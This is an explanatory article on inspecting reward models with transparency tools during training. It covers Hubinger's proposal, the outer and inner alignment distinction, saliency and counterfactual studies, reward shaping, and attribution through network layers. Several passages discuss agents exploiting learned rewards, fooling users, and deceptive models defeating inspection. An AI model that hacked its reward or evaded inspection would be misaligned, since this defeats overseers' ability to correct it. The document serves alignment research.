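# Inspecting a reward model with transparency tools, without help from the model

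## The proposal that a person inspect the reward model during training

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to behaviour, such as an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements and then train a second system, the policy or agent, to obtain high scores from it. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but have no formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. If a programmer writes the reward by hand, as a function of the robot's sensors, the robot will often maximise that function without doing what people wanted.

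An agent can gain by exploiting errors in how its reward model generalised from its data, and people who watch only the agent's behaviour may notice late or not at all. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme in which a person also inspects the reward model during training and gives feedback on what they find. The person uses transparency tools, which are any methods that show how a network computes its output. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He called the scheme "narrow reward modeling + transparency tools" and compared it with ten others on theoretical grounds, without running experiments.

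### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People are poor at giving consistent scores and rather better at saying which of two things they prefer. The usual training data are therefore preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(A) and r(B), and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

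P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero to one half. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues write the same formula as a ratio, e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0), and compare it with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

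Training adjusts the network's weights so that the model gives a high probability to the choices people made. For a single pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The push on the score difference is one minus that probability, so it is 0.27 when the person agrees with the model and 0.73 when the person disagrees. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly change the model.

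The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score by itself means nothing to a person inspecting the network. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero for this reason. The data record which answer won but not why. If the longer answer was also the better one in nearly every pair, a network that measures length will have almost the same loss as one that measures quality.

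People also make mistakes, so in the 2017 experiments the team assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap in scores.

Those experiments used simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors compared clips of one or two seconds, took three to five seconds over each comparison, and spent between half an hour and five hours per task. Their feedback covered less than 1% of what the agent did. This saves expensive human time, but it also means that a learned score replaced human judgment for the rest of the agent's behaviour, which no person reviewed.

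### Reward modelling on one domain

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned this technique into a general research programme at the AI company DeepMind. In their design, the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. Both networks train at the same time. The agent acts, the user gives feedback on some of its actions, the reward model updates on that feedback, and the agent continues training on the updated scores.

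Training the reward model alongside the agent gives a user the chance to notice when the agent exploits it and to mark that behavior down, so the reward model can learn from the correction. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers instead froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its actual score in the game collapsed.

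Separating the reward model from the policy also gives a person a natural network to inspect. The argument is that if you understand the reward model, you know what behaviour the agent's training encourages. Leike and colleagues also expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy if judging an outcome is easier than producing it, but they offer no measurements to support this. Even if judging is easier, the reward model may not be easier to interpret, because developers commonly build it from a language model as large as the one they are training.

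Games have a built-in score, so researchers can measure how far a learned reward strays from the true one. Across nine Atari games, the learned rewards tracked the true ones well in some (Beamrider, Hero, Q\*bert) and badly in others (Private Eye, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge). Outside games, there is usually no true score to compare against. Developers can test the reward model on human judgements kept out of its training, but this test covers only the kinds of cases that people thought to judge.

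Hubinger uses "narrow" for the version of this programme that stays within one problem, domain or environment and leaves out recursive reward modelling, in which earlier agents help the user judge later ones.

### Hubinger's version, step by step

The proposal begins with ordinary reward modelling. In a hypothetical case where an agent drafts replies to a bank's customers, people compare drafts, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores while people continue to compare drafts.

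The developers next add a detector for inputs unlike those in training, and train the agent to halt when it meets one. For example, the agent handles a question about a mortgage as usual but halts at a message in a language that never occurred in training. This is meant to avoid relying on how either network generalises to unfamiliar inputs. Leike and colleagues had proposed a similar agent, which defers to a human or acts cautiously when its uncertainty is high, but they warned that doing this reliably would take better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could supply in 2018.

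The person then inspects the reward model with transparency tools. They might find, for example, that the score rises with every apology in a draft, whether or not the draft answers the customer. They give feedback on that internal behaviour as well as on the drafts. Hubinger intends this feedback to enter training directly, but he gives no formula for turning "this part of the network responds to apologies, and it shouldn't" into a change to the weights.

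Finally, the person inspects the agent in the same way. If the inspection turns up something bad, the developers throw the model away and start again. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot, borrowing the usage from Chris Olah, a researcher known for his work on interpreting neural networks. This only helps if the inspection finds the problem, and when discussing another of the eleven schemes, Hubinger doubted that transparency tools would hold up against a deceptive model that was actively trying to defeat them.

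Most of these parts already existed in 2018. Leike and colleagues discussed interpretability, but mainly as one way to establish trust in an agent after training had worked. Hubinger adds the idea of having a person inspect the reward model's internals during training, as a second source of human feedback.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger judged the eleven schemes using a distinction from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper splits the problem of getting a trained system to do what its developers intend into two gaps. Outer alignment closes the gap between the developers' intentions and the training objective. Inner alignment closes the gap between the training objective and whatever objective the trained network itself pursues, if it pursues one.

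Their example of an inner failure is an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may competently head for the red objects. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger says people tend to miss this possibility because they select a model for scoring well on an objective and then assume that the model is trying to achieve that objective.

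In the scheme with a learned reward, the red door can cause a failure in either the reward model or the agent. If every door in the preference pairs that people supplied was red, the reward model may have learned to score redness. This is an outer failure, and a person with good enough tools could find it by inspecting the reward model. If the reward model scores doors correctly but the agent learned to steer towards red, inspecting the reward model would not reveal the problem, so the scheme needs the person to inspect the agent as well.

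Hubinger says outer alignment here depends on whether the reward model is correct on every input that the agent treats as familiar. So the more unfamiliar inputs the detector lets through, the more inputs the reward model has to get right. Inner alignment requires that a person with transparency tools can keep deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour from developing in either network. This includes the reward model, because it is also trained and might come to run its own search or planning process.

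The 2019 paper also gives the main reason for looking inside the model. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented within it. Whether a network does this depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour, because a thing can be effective without searching, as a bottle cap is at keeping water in a bottle.

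The researcher Alex Turner rejects the division into outer and inner alignment, according to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He objects to the whole strategy of capturing what we want in an objective to a very high degree and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. He thinks each step introduces either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. A reader who was summarising Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* for a newsletter raised a narrower point in the comments on the blog version. Hubinger tests outer alignment by considering what behaviour would be optimal for the training objective, but for arguably any objective, the optimal behaviour is to hack the mechanism that computes it.

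Both objections are stronger against requiring a perfect objective than against inspecting the reward model. If a person finds that apologies raise the score, that fault is worth correcting even if no reward model could withstand unlimited optimisation. But correcting such faults doesn't show that the model would pass Hubinger's test, which he meant seriously.

The meanings of "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" have since changed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways. The older definitions fit a reward model better because they separate a fault in the score from a fault in the agent trained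 on it.

### Hubinger's verdicts

Hubinger finds it very hard to determine whether the proposal is outer aligned. The outcome depends on how good the person's feedback is, both on behaviour and on internals, and on how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It also depends on whether the reward model develops optimisation of its own and whether the agent can fool the user into thinking it is doing well. These factors all interact during training, so there is no fixed end point to analyse.

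His answer on inner alignment is also conditional. He says the scheme works if a human with transparency tools can prevent the bad developments. He suggests that the person might do this indirectly, by verifying simpler properties that rule out deception. One such property is myopia, which roughly means that the agent chooses its output by a fixed standard for the present step or episode, not by later consequences. Requiring myopia could restrict the scheme to domains where the reward is also myopic, which he considers a potentially serious limitation.

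The other two tests concern how efficient the training is and how useful the resulting system is. Reward modelling needs only feedback from people, not demonstrations, and feedback may be easier to obtain and more reliable. He leaves open whether it is the most efficient way to train for poorly defined tasks. Keeping the agent to one domain reduces the reliance on shaky generalisation, but it also means the method yields only relatively narrow systems. If economic demand turns out to be for general systems, developers will have a strong reason to use another method. Six years later, the most prominent AI systems are general-purpose models, so this objection is now stronger, although a developer can still train a general model on one domain at a time.

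Readers of the blog version disagreed about how far to trust the scheme. One commenter graded all eleven schemes by whether he would trust the resulting system in novel domains, and gave this one "medium", higher than most. Another replied that it seemed among the least trustworthy, since it lacks the recursive safety checks that model assistance gives other schemes. The first commenter answered that recursion was more trouble than it was worth, because it selects for whatever scores well under the selection process. He also conceded that "narrow reward modeling", as he understood the phrase, contains important unsolved problems. The disagreement depends on whether model assistance mostly adds checking power, which would make its absence a handicap, or mostly adds another target for optimisation to exploit, in which case a person alone may be the safer inspector.

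Hubinger has since given a reason to favour inspecting a model's internals. In the 2025 essay he argues that judging models by their behaviour will probably get harder as they become more capable, but he sees no comparable fundamental reason why judging them by their internals must get harder too. He writes that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during an evaluation, but that it is less clear that it can better avoid thinking about the act. The argument concerns models in general and rests on no measurement, and its plausibility depends on tools that can pick out the relevant thought.

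### What counts as unaided

In Hubinger's scheme, the person overseeing training "gets no help from the model". He contrasts this with relaxed adversarial training, which also pushes a model away from catastrophic behaviour, but where a human judges that behaviour with a model's help. In another of the eleven schemes, that help comes from a previous version of the model being inspected. So an overseer is unaided if they use transparency tools but get no help from the model being trained or any version of it, including copies, earlier checkpoints and fine-tuned descendants.

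A person still counts as unaided when using ordinary software, or a small network fitted to the reward model's internal numbers to detect one property or split those numbers into simpler parts. These tools produce measurements, and the person decides what the measurements mean.

Oversight that uses a separate language model to label features is harder to classify. Tools can break a network's internal state into thousands of components, called features, and researchers often have a language model read the texts that activate each feature and propose a name for it. This labeller is not the model under training, so by Hubinger's wording the person is still unaided. It is sensible to draw the line according to the work the labeller does. It is a tool if it only proposes names and the person can read the underlying texts and reject a name. The oversight becomes assisted once a model searches for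 faults, chooses which findings the person sees, or recommends a verdict. It is also assisted if the labeller is a version of the policy, even one that only proposes names, because a fault in the policy could then distort the labels.

An unaided person may not be able to do this job. Leike and colleagues listed things that people cannot evaluate directly, and their example of something too high-dimensional was "the internal activations of a neural network". They concluded that unaided humans could not solve such tasks with reward modelling, and proposed applying it recursively instead. Under Hubinger's scheme, the person gives feedback on exactly such internals. The two positions are compatible only if transparency tools can reduce millions of numbers to a readable form without losing the information that matters.

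### Which rewards a person can open in 2026

The proposal assumes that a single network produces the reward score. Developers in 2026 still use such networks, and a person with access to the weights can trace the score back through the network. But developers also use other sources of reward, often several in the same training run. Some instead use a language model that writes out a judgement before giving a grade. The judgement is easy to read, but it may not reflect the computation that produced the grade, and there may be no single output number to trace.

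A rubric is a written list of criteria that anyone who has it can read, but a language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and that model is as opaque as any other. Automatic checks, such as running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, contain no learned network. A person can inspect these checks by reading their code, so transparency tools are useful only for inspecting the agent.

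Outsiders can inspect only the reward models that developers release. Universities and some companies have published the weights of learned scorers and judging models, and anyone with enough computing power can examine their internals. The leading AI companies generally keep the reward models behind their flagship systems private. Independent researchers therefore mostly study the internals of published reward models, and only the companies can check whether the findings hold for the private ones.

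## Which inputs change the score, and when that changes behaviour

The simplest way to inspect a reward model is to change its input and see how the score changes. Anyone who can run the model can do this by blurring or rewriting the input, but computing gradients also requires access to the weights.

### Saliency, occlusion and counterfactual inputs

Gradient saliency takes one input and returns a number for each part of it, such as each pixel of an image. For a pixel, the number is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel's brightness, or how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. An image of these numbers is called a saliency map. For text, the derivative is with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the network.

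A derivative describes only the effect of small changes. If the score has levelled off, a pixel can have a derivative near zero even though removing the whole object would change the score a great deal. An occlusion map shows the effect of larger changes. The software blurs one region of the input at a time, reruns the model, and records how far the score moved, producing a heat map of the regions where blurring changes the score. This suits images in which blocks of pixels carry much more meaning than single pixels.

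A counterfactual input is one that a person builds to test a particular idea. Suppose the person inspecting the bank's reward model suspects that apologies raise the score. They delete the apology from a draft, change nothing else, and compare the two scores. If the score stays the same, the suspicion was wrong for that draft.

A saliency map shows that the score depends on something in a region, but several explanations usually fit the same map, so the map can only suggest one. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. It also used counterfactuals to test claims drawn from three types of map, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. The paper studied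 agents, but the step from map to explanation is the same for a reward model.

### The reward model that penalised visible goals

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell believed they were the first to apply these tools to a learned reward function. Earlier researchers had fitted a decision tree to a reward function and interpreted the tree instead, so they could miss a fault in the reward function that the simpler tree didn't reproduce.

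The team trained its reward models to predict the true reward on recordings of an expert agent, without using human judgements. They expected this to produce more accurate rewards than noisy human data would, which makes the faults they found more striking. Without human data, though, the study can't show which faults human comparisons introduce.

Their simplest environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. A goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model received two greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels, one from before each move and one from after.

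The true rule needs both images, because the agent hides the goal when it reaches that square. The program finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent is on that square in the second. But almost all the bright areas in the saliency maps were in the second image, so the network could not be following this rule. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere in the second image, and 1 otherwise.

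They then built three inputs that never occur in CoinFlipGoal:

| Input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block on the board | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | negative |

The first two results matched the guess. The third did not, since the guess predicted 0. It led to a better description: the network lowered the score for visible goal blocks. In training there was only one goal, and it disappeared only when the agent covered it, so a penalty for visible goals gave almost the same outputs as a reward for reaching them. This is the red door problem occurring in the reward model.

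The researchers also trained reward models on two Atari games and inspected them with occlusion maps, because the important objects cover many pixels. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the map usually highlighted the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it highlighted the score display. Seaquest updates its display as soon as the player earns a point, so a network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits changed. This doesn't work in Breakout, because its display updates one step too late.

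To check, the team ran the same reward models with the score display removed. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. Tests of reward-learning methods on Atari should therefore hide the score, because otherwise a method can look successful without having learned anything about the game.

### When the wrong reward trains the right behaviour

Michaud and colleagues next put the CoinFlipGoal reward model in a new environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in both corners. The model's outputs were wrong almost everywhere. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative values otherwise. Yet an agent trained on these outputs earned almost the same true reward as one trained on the true reward itself.

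Judging by the numbers, this is probably because covering one of two goals leaves the other visible, so reaching a goal still scores higher than anything else the agent can do. An agent responds to differences in score between its options, and those differences still favoured reaching a goal.

The noisy Seaquest model also trained a usable agent. With the display removed, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 540, which Michaud and colleagues call "somewhat comparable" to the 712 scored with the display present. An agent trained on the true reward without the display scored 934, so the noisy model's agent reached 58% of that. In Breakout, where the model tracked the ball as one would hope, the agent trained on the learned reward without the display reached 35% of the true-reward score (90 against 259). The study gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread, so the comparison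 is rough, but the model with the more sensible-looking heat map did not train a better agent by this measure.

A surprising reward can also do harm later. The researchers imagine adding an object to the gridworld that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn nothing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a flaw that behaviour alone would not reveal. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

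Anyone who finds something odd in a reward model needs to know whether it could change behaviour in any environment that matters, because some changes to a reward provably can't.

### Potential shaping

Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s. Researchers call Φ a potential. Potential shaping replaces a reward r with

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s'. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later.

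Each state's potential is added to the total when the agent arrives and subtracted when it moves on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) remains. The first term is zero if the final state has zero potential, and it approaches zero in an endless episode with γ below 1. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

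For example, take γ = 1 and an agent that can reach a goal through a corridor or through a yard, with a true reward of 1 for arriving. Let the potentials be 2 at the start, 5 in the corridor, −10 in the yard and 0 at the goal. The rewards on the corridor route are now 5 − 2 = 3 for the first step and 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 for the second. On the yard route they are −12 and 11. Each route now totals −1 instead of 1. A person who looked only at the second step would report that the reward model penalises reaching the goal from the corridor, even though this reward produces the same behaviour as the original.

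Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if scaling and shaping can turn one into the other. They cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell that any addition other than shaping changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

### Offsets that depend only on the prompt

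A language reward model usually scores a whole answer at once. The prompt x is then the starting state, and the counterpart of Φ(s_0) is a number c(x) that depends on the prompt and on nothing in the answer. Adding it to the score gives r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) for every answer y, and for any two answers

r'(x, A) − r'(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the predicted preference and the loss stay the same for every preference pair. Preference data therefore can't determine c(x). A network may end up with a large offset for some prompts and a small one for others, and no comparison between two answers to the same prompt would correct it.

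The offset also drops out of the trained policy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the policy that training approximates when a penalty keeps it close to the base model it started from:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and β sets how far the reward can move the policy from the base model. Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(β c(x)), so this factor cancels.

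Scaling the scores matters more here than in a game. Doubling them all keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, still picks the same answer. But in the formula, doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves further from the base model. Doubling also raises a predicted preference of 73% to 88%.

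If the bank's reward model scores every draft three points higher when the customer asks about a mortgage, the increase will not affect training. A saliency map could still be bright on the word "mortgage" for this reason alone, which would be a false alarm. The person inspecting the model can avoid this by making the map for the difference between the scores of two drafts that answer the same message. The subtraction removes the three points but keeps effects that depend on the answer, such as extra points for an apology.

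The offset does matter if developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to discard the lowest-scoring conversations from a dataset.

### Measuring and removing harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues turned the idea of equivalence into a measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC distance. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

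The average E runs over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A. If someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, the added terms contain Φ(s) and Φ(s') with the opposite sign and cancel them, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and exactly opposed rewards at distance 1. *STARC* (2023), a framework for distances of this kind, restates the procedure as removing the shaping, normalising the size and measuring what is left.

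Gleave and colleagues prove that if the EPIC distance between two rewards is small, the best policy for one loses little reward when measured by the other, even in an environment with different dynamics. This holds only if the transitions used to compute the distance include those that the best policies for both rewards would make, and people often don't know these in advance. A large distance does not guarantee a large loss. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so nothing is lost even if the two rewards are opposed.

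EPIC also requires a second reward for comparison, and the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another. They argue that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at it.

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses equivalence without a reference reward. Its software searches all the shaped versions of a learned reward for the one that is easiest to read, and shows that one to the person. A small neural network represents the potential and is trained to make the reward either sparse, with as many values as possible near zero, or smooth, with little change from one step to the next. The search uses only the reward model's outputs.

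On a 10 by 10 gridworld, a reward of 1 for reaching a corner was hidden under several kinds of shaping, including a random one that made the picture unreadable. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original each time. With rewards learned from artificial preference comparisons, preprocessing made the goal square somewhat easier to see, but the picture was still noisy. In mountain car, a control task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, preprocessing made the curves clearly simpler, but they were still noisy.

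Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise probably consists of real errors in the learned reward, because the same procedure produced clean curves from simply shaped versions of the true mountain car reward. For an overseer, the most useful part of the method may be that it separates differences that can't matter from those that might.

Jenner and Gleave also point out that their equivalence can be too broad. Shaping keeps the best policy the same but can make it easier or harder to find, so two equivalent rewards may train different agents in practice. The equivalence is also too narrow, because it preserves behaviour under all dynamics, and people usually care about only some of them.

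### Automating the search for counterfactuals

A person who builds counterfactuals by hand tests only the changes they think of. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated the search for counterfactuals. Their software takes a stretch of an agent's behaviour, finds a different sequence of actions from the same starting state, and shows the person both, with the average reward for each. If driving straight gets +4 and swerving gets +2, the person can guess that the reward model penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane.

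The software scores each candidate pair on six criteria: a large difference in reward, similar behaviour, variety across the pairs, a starting point where the agent's choice matters, an alternative an agent might plausibly follow, and short length. A tree search that tries many continuations found better pairs than two simpler methods.

The team tested it on one learned reward in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A second neural network, standing in for the human, was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object. It then predicted the rewards of pairs it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so the pairs contain usable information but left much of the reward function unexplained. A large difference in reward was the criterion most closely linked to good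 predictions. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people, whom they did not test.

### Deleting and changing parts of a text

Deleting part of the text is the nearest equivalent to an occlusion map for language. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, with reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They removed the question, paired solutions with the wrong questions, replaced the question's numbers with random ones, or cut some of the solution's steps.

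Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing every step to leave only the final answer changed them most. The researchers argue from this that the models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem.

A change in score might be the same for every solution to a question, which would leave their ranking unchanged, so the researchers also checked the rankings. They had a language model write several solutions to each problem and used a small reward model to pick one. Across four benchmarks, the language model's average accuracy without selection was 64.4%. Picking the best of 16 solutions raised it to 66.5%, or 66.1% when the reward model wasn't shown the question. With only four solutions, the figures were 66.2% and 65.3%, so hiding the question halved the gain. These differences are small, but they matter to users because they reflect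 which answer the system returns.

Replacing the numbers in a question changed the scores much more than removing the question did, so the network must have been using the question. A worked solution often repeats the relevant numbers, so removing the question may take away little information, while a contradictory question creates a mismatch the network can detect. Deleting an input and replacing it can therefore give different impressions of how much it matters. Xu and colleagues show that these models are poor at detecting a missing question, but not that they make no use of the question when it is present.

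### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The person inspecting the model reads the tokens sorted by score, and needs no hypothesis in advance and no help from another model.

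The lists differed even between models from the same developer. One model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. Another scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

To compare the models' rankings with people's, the researchers used a website where about 12,500 visitors had ranked thousands of things and concepts by choosing between pairs. Out of more than 7,300 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers suspect that such groups appear disproportionately in training answers that people rejected as unsafe.

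A related search found "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring short answers, both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. Unlike an offset that depends only on the prompt, a penalty that applies to a word across prompts changes the difference in score between an answer that contains the word and one that doesn't, so training can pass the penalty on to the policy.

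In its 2026 study, the same group repeated the search with 54 prompts and counted words from published psychological word lists. On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers found the same split in the base models before any reward training. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical preference data and settings.

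In the 2025 study, reward models with the same base, developer and size tended to produce similar rankings. Models in a large cluster may therefore agree because they inherited the same bias, which weakens the argument that such a cluster is probably correct.

### What these searches miss

Ranking single tokens can't reveal a preference for long answers, one of the best-measured faults of reward models, because every answer on the list has the same length. It also misses high-scoring combinations of tokens. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 66 billion two-token answers, too many to score, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to search for high-scoring strings by swapping one token at a time. On the original prompt, they found a three-token answer, "LIFE." with a formatting mark in front, that scored 4.9 points above the best single token for the same model. On the Bradley-Terry scale,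 that gap means a predicted preference of more than 99% for the three-token answer. This kind of search can prove that such an answer exists, but not that it is the worst one.

Many of the extreme answers would never occur, because the formula for the trained policy multiplies the base model's probability by the score. An answer that the base model almost never gives therefore needs an enormous score to appear. Christian and colleagues say it is unclear how the patterns they found carry over to policies trained under such a penalty.

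Changing one thing at a time can also hide a fault. If a reward model gives extra points for an apology anywhere in a draft, and the draft apologises twice, deleting only one apology doesn't change the score. A fault that depends on a rare phrase stays hidden until someone tries that phrase. Michaud and colleagues warned that their own tools could give engineers a false sense of security, because the tools can expose some problems but may miss others.

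Even a successful test doesn't show how a network computes its score. Two networks can give the same score on every input a person tries but compute it in different ways, as the true rule and the learned rule did throughout CoinFlipGoal. To tell them apart, the person has to think of an input that they score differently or examine the computation between the input and the score.

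## Tracing a score through the network

A reward model is easier to trace than a text generator in one respect, because it outputs only one number. A text generator outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary, so a person has to choose which tokens to compare before tracing anything. Developers usually build a reward model from a trained text generator by replacing only the last step, which produces the numbers for the vocabulary, with a simpler one that produces a score. The rest of the network is as large and complicated as before.

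Mohammed Suhail Nadaf built an open-source library around this difference. The April 2026 preprint *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the library and includes tests on two published reward models.

### The reward direction and the split of a score

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole text. Developers therefore compute the score from the last token. If h is its activation after the final layer, the score is

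r = w_r · h + b

where w_r is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For example, if h = (2, 1, 5), w_r = (1, −2, 0) and b = 0.5, the score is 2 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The 5 makes no difference because its weight is zero. In general, only the part of h that lies along w_r affects the score, which is why w_r is called the reward direction. Training fixes it, so the person doesn't have to choose it.

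Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's activation on its own. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each computes a list of numbers and adds it to what is already there. In a network with L layers, the final activation is therefore a sum:

h = e + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + … + A_L + M_L

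Here e is the activation that the last token starts with, and A and M are what the attention and MLP parts add. The dot product of w_r with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score splits in the same way:

r = w_r·e + w_r·A₁ + w_r·M₁ + … + w_r·A_L + w_r·M_L + b

Each term is one part's contribution, and splitting a score this way is called attribution. If layer 1 added (1, 0, 5) and layer 2 added (1, 1, 0) in the example above, their contributions are 1 and −1. The split shows that layer 2 lowered the score by 1, which can't be seen from the total of 0.5. A network with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP parts, so its score splits into 65 contributions and b.

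For a preference pair, the person subtracts one answer's contributions from the other's. The constant b cancels, and the results add up to the difference between the two scores. Any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels from this total too.

In practice, the split needs one correction because models based on Llama divide h by a measure of its overall size just before the last step. A part can therefore change the score without adding anything along w_r. For example, if h = (3, 4), w_r = (1, 0), and we divide h by its length, 5, the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing the part that supplied the 4 reduces the length to 3 and raises the score to 1, even though that part's contribution was zero.

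Nadaf leaves this rescaling out of the split but keeps it when computing the score. The preprint also says that the contributions plus b should match the model's score up to rounding error, which can't be true in general if only the score includes the rescaling. Rescaling every contribution as the network rescaled h makes the split exact for a given text. The two answers in a pair will usually need different rescalings.

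### Reading the score layer by layer

The same sum can be stopped at an earlier layer. After layer 10, for instance, the activation contains only what the first ten layers added, and its dot product with w_r gives a provisional score. Nadaf calls this method the Reward Lens, after the logit lens, a 2020 tool for reading a text generator's provisional predictions.

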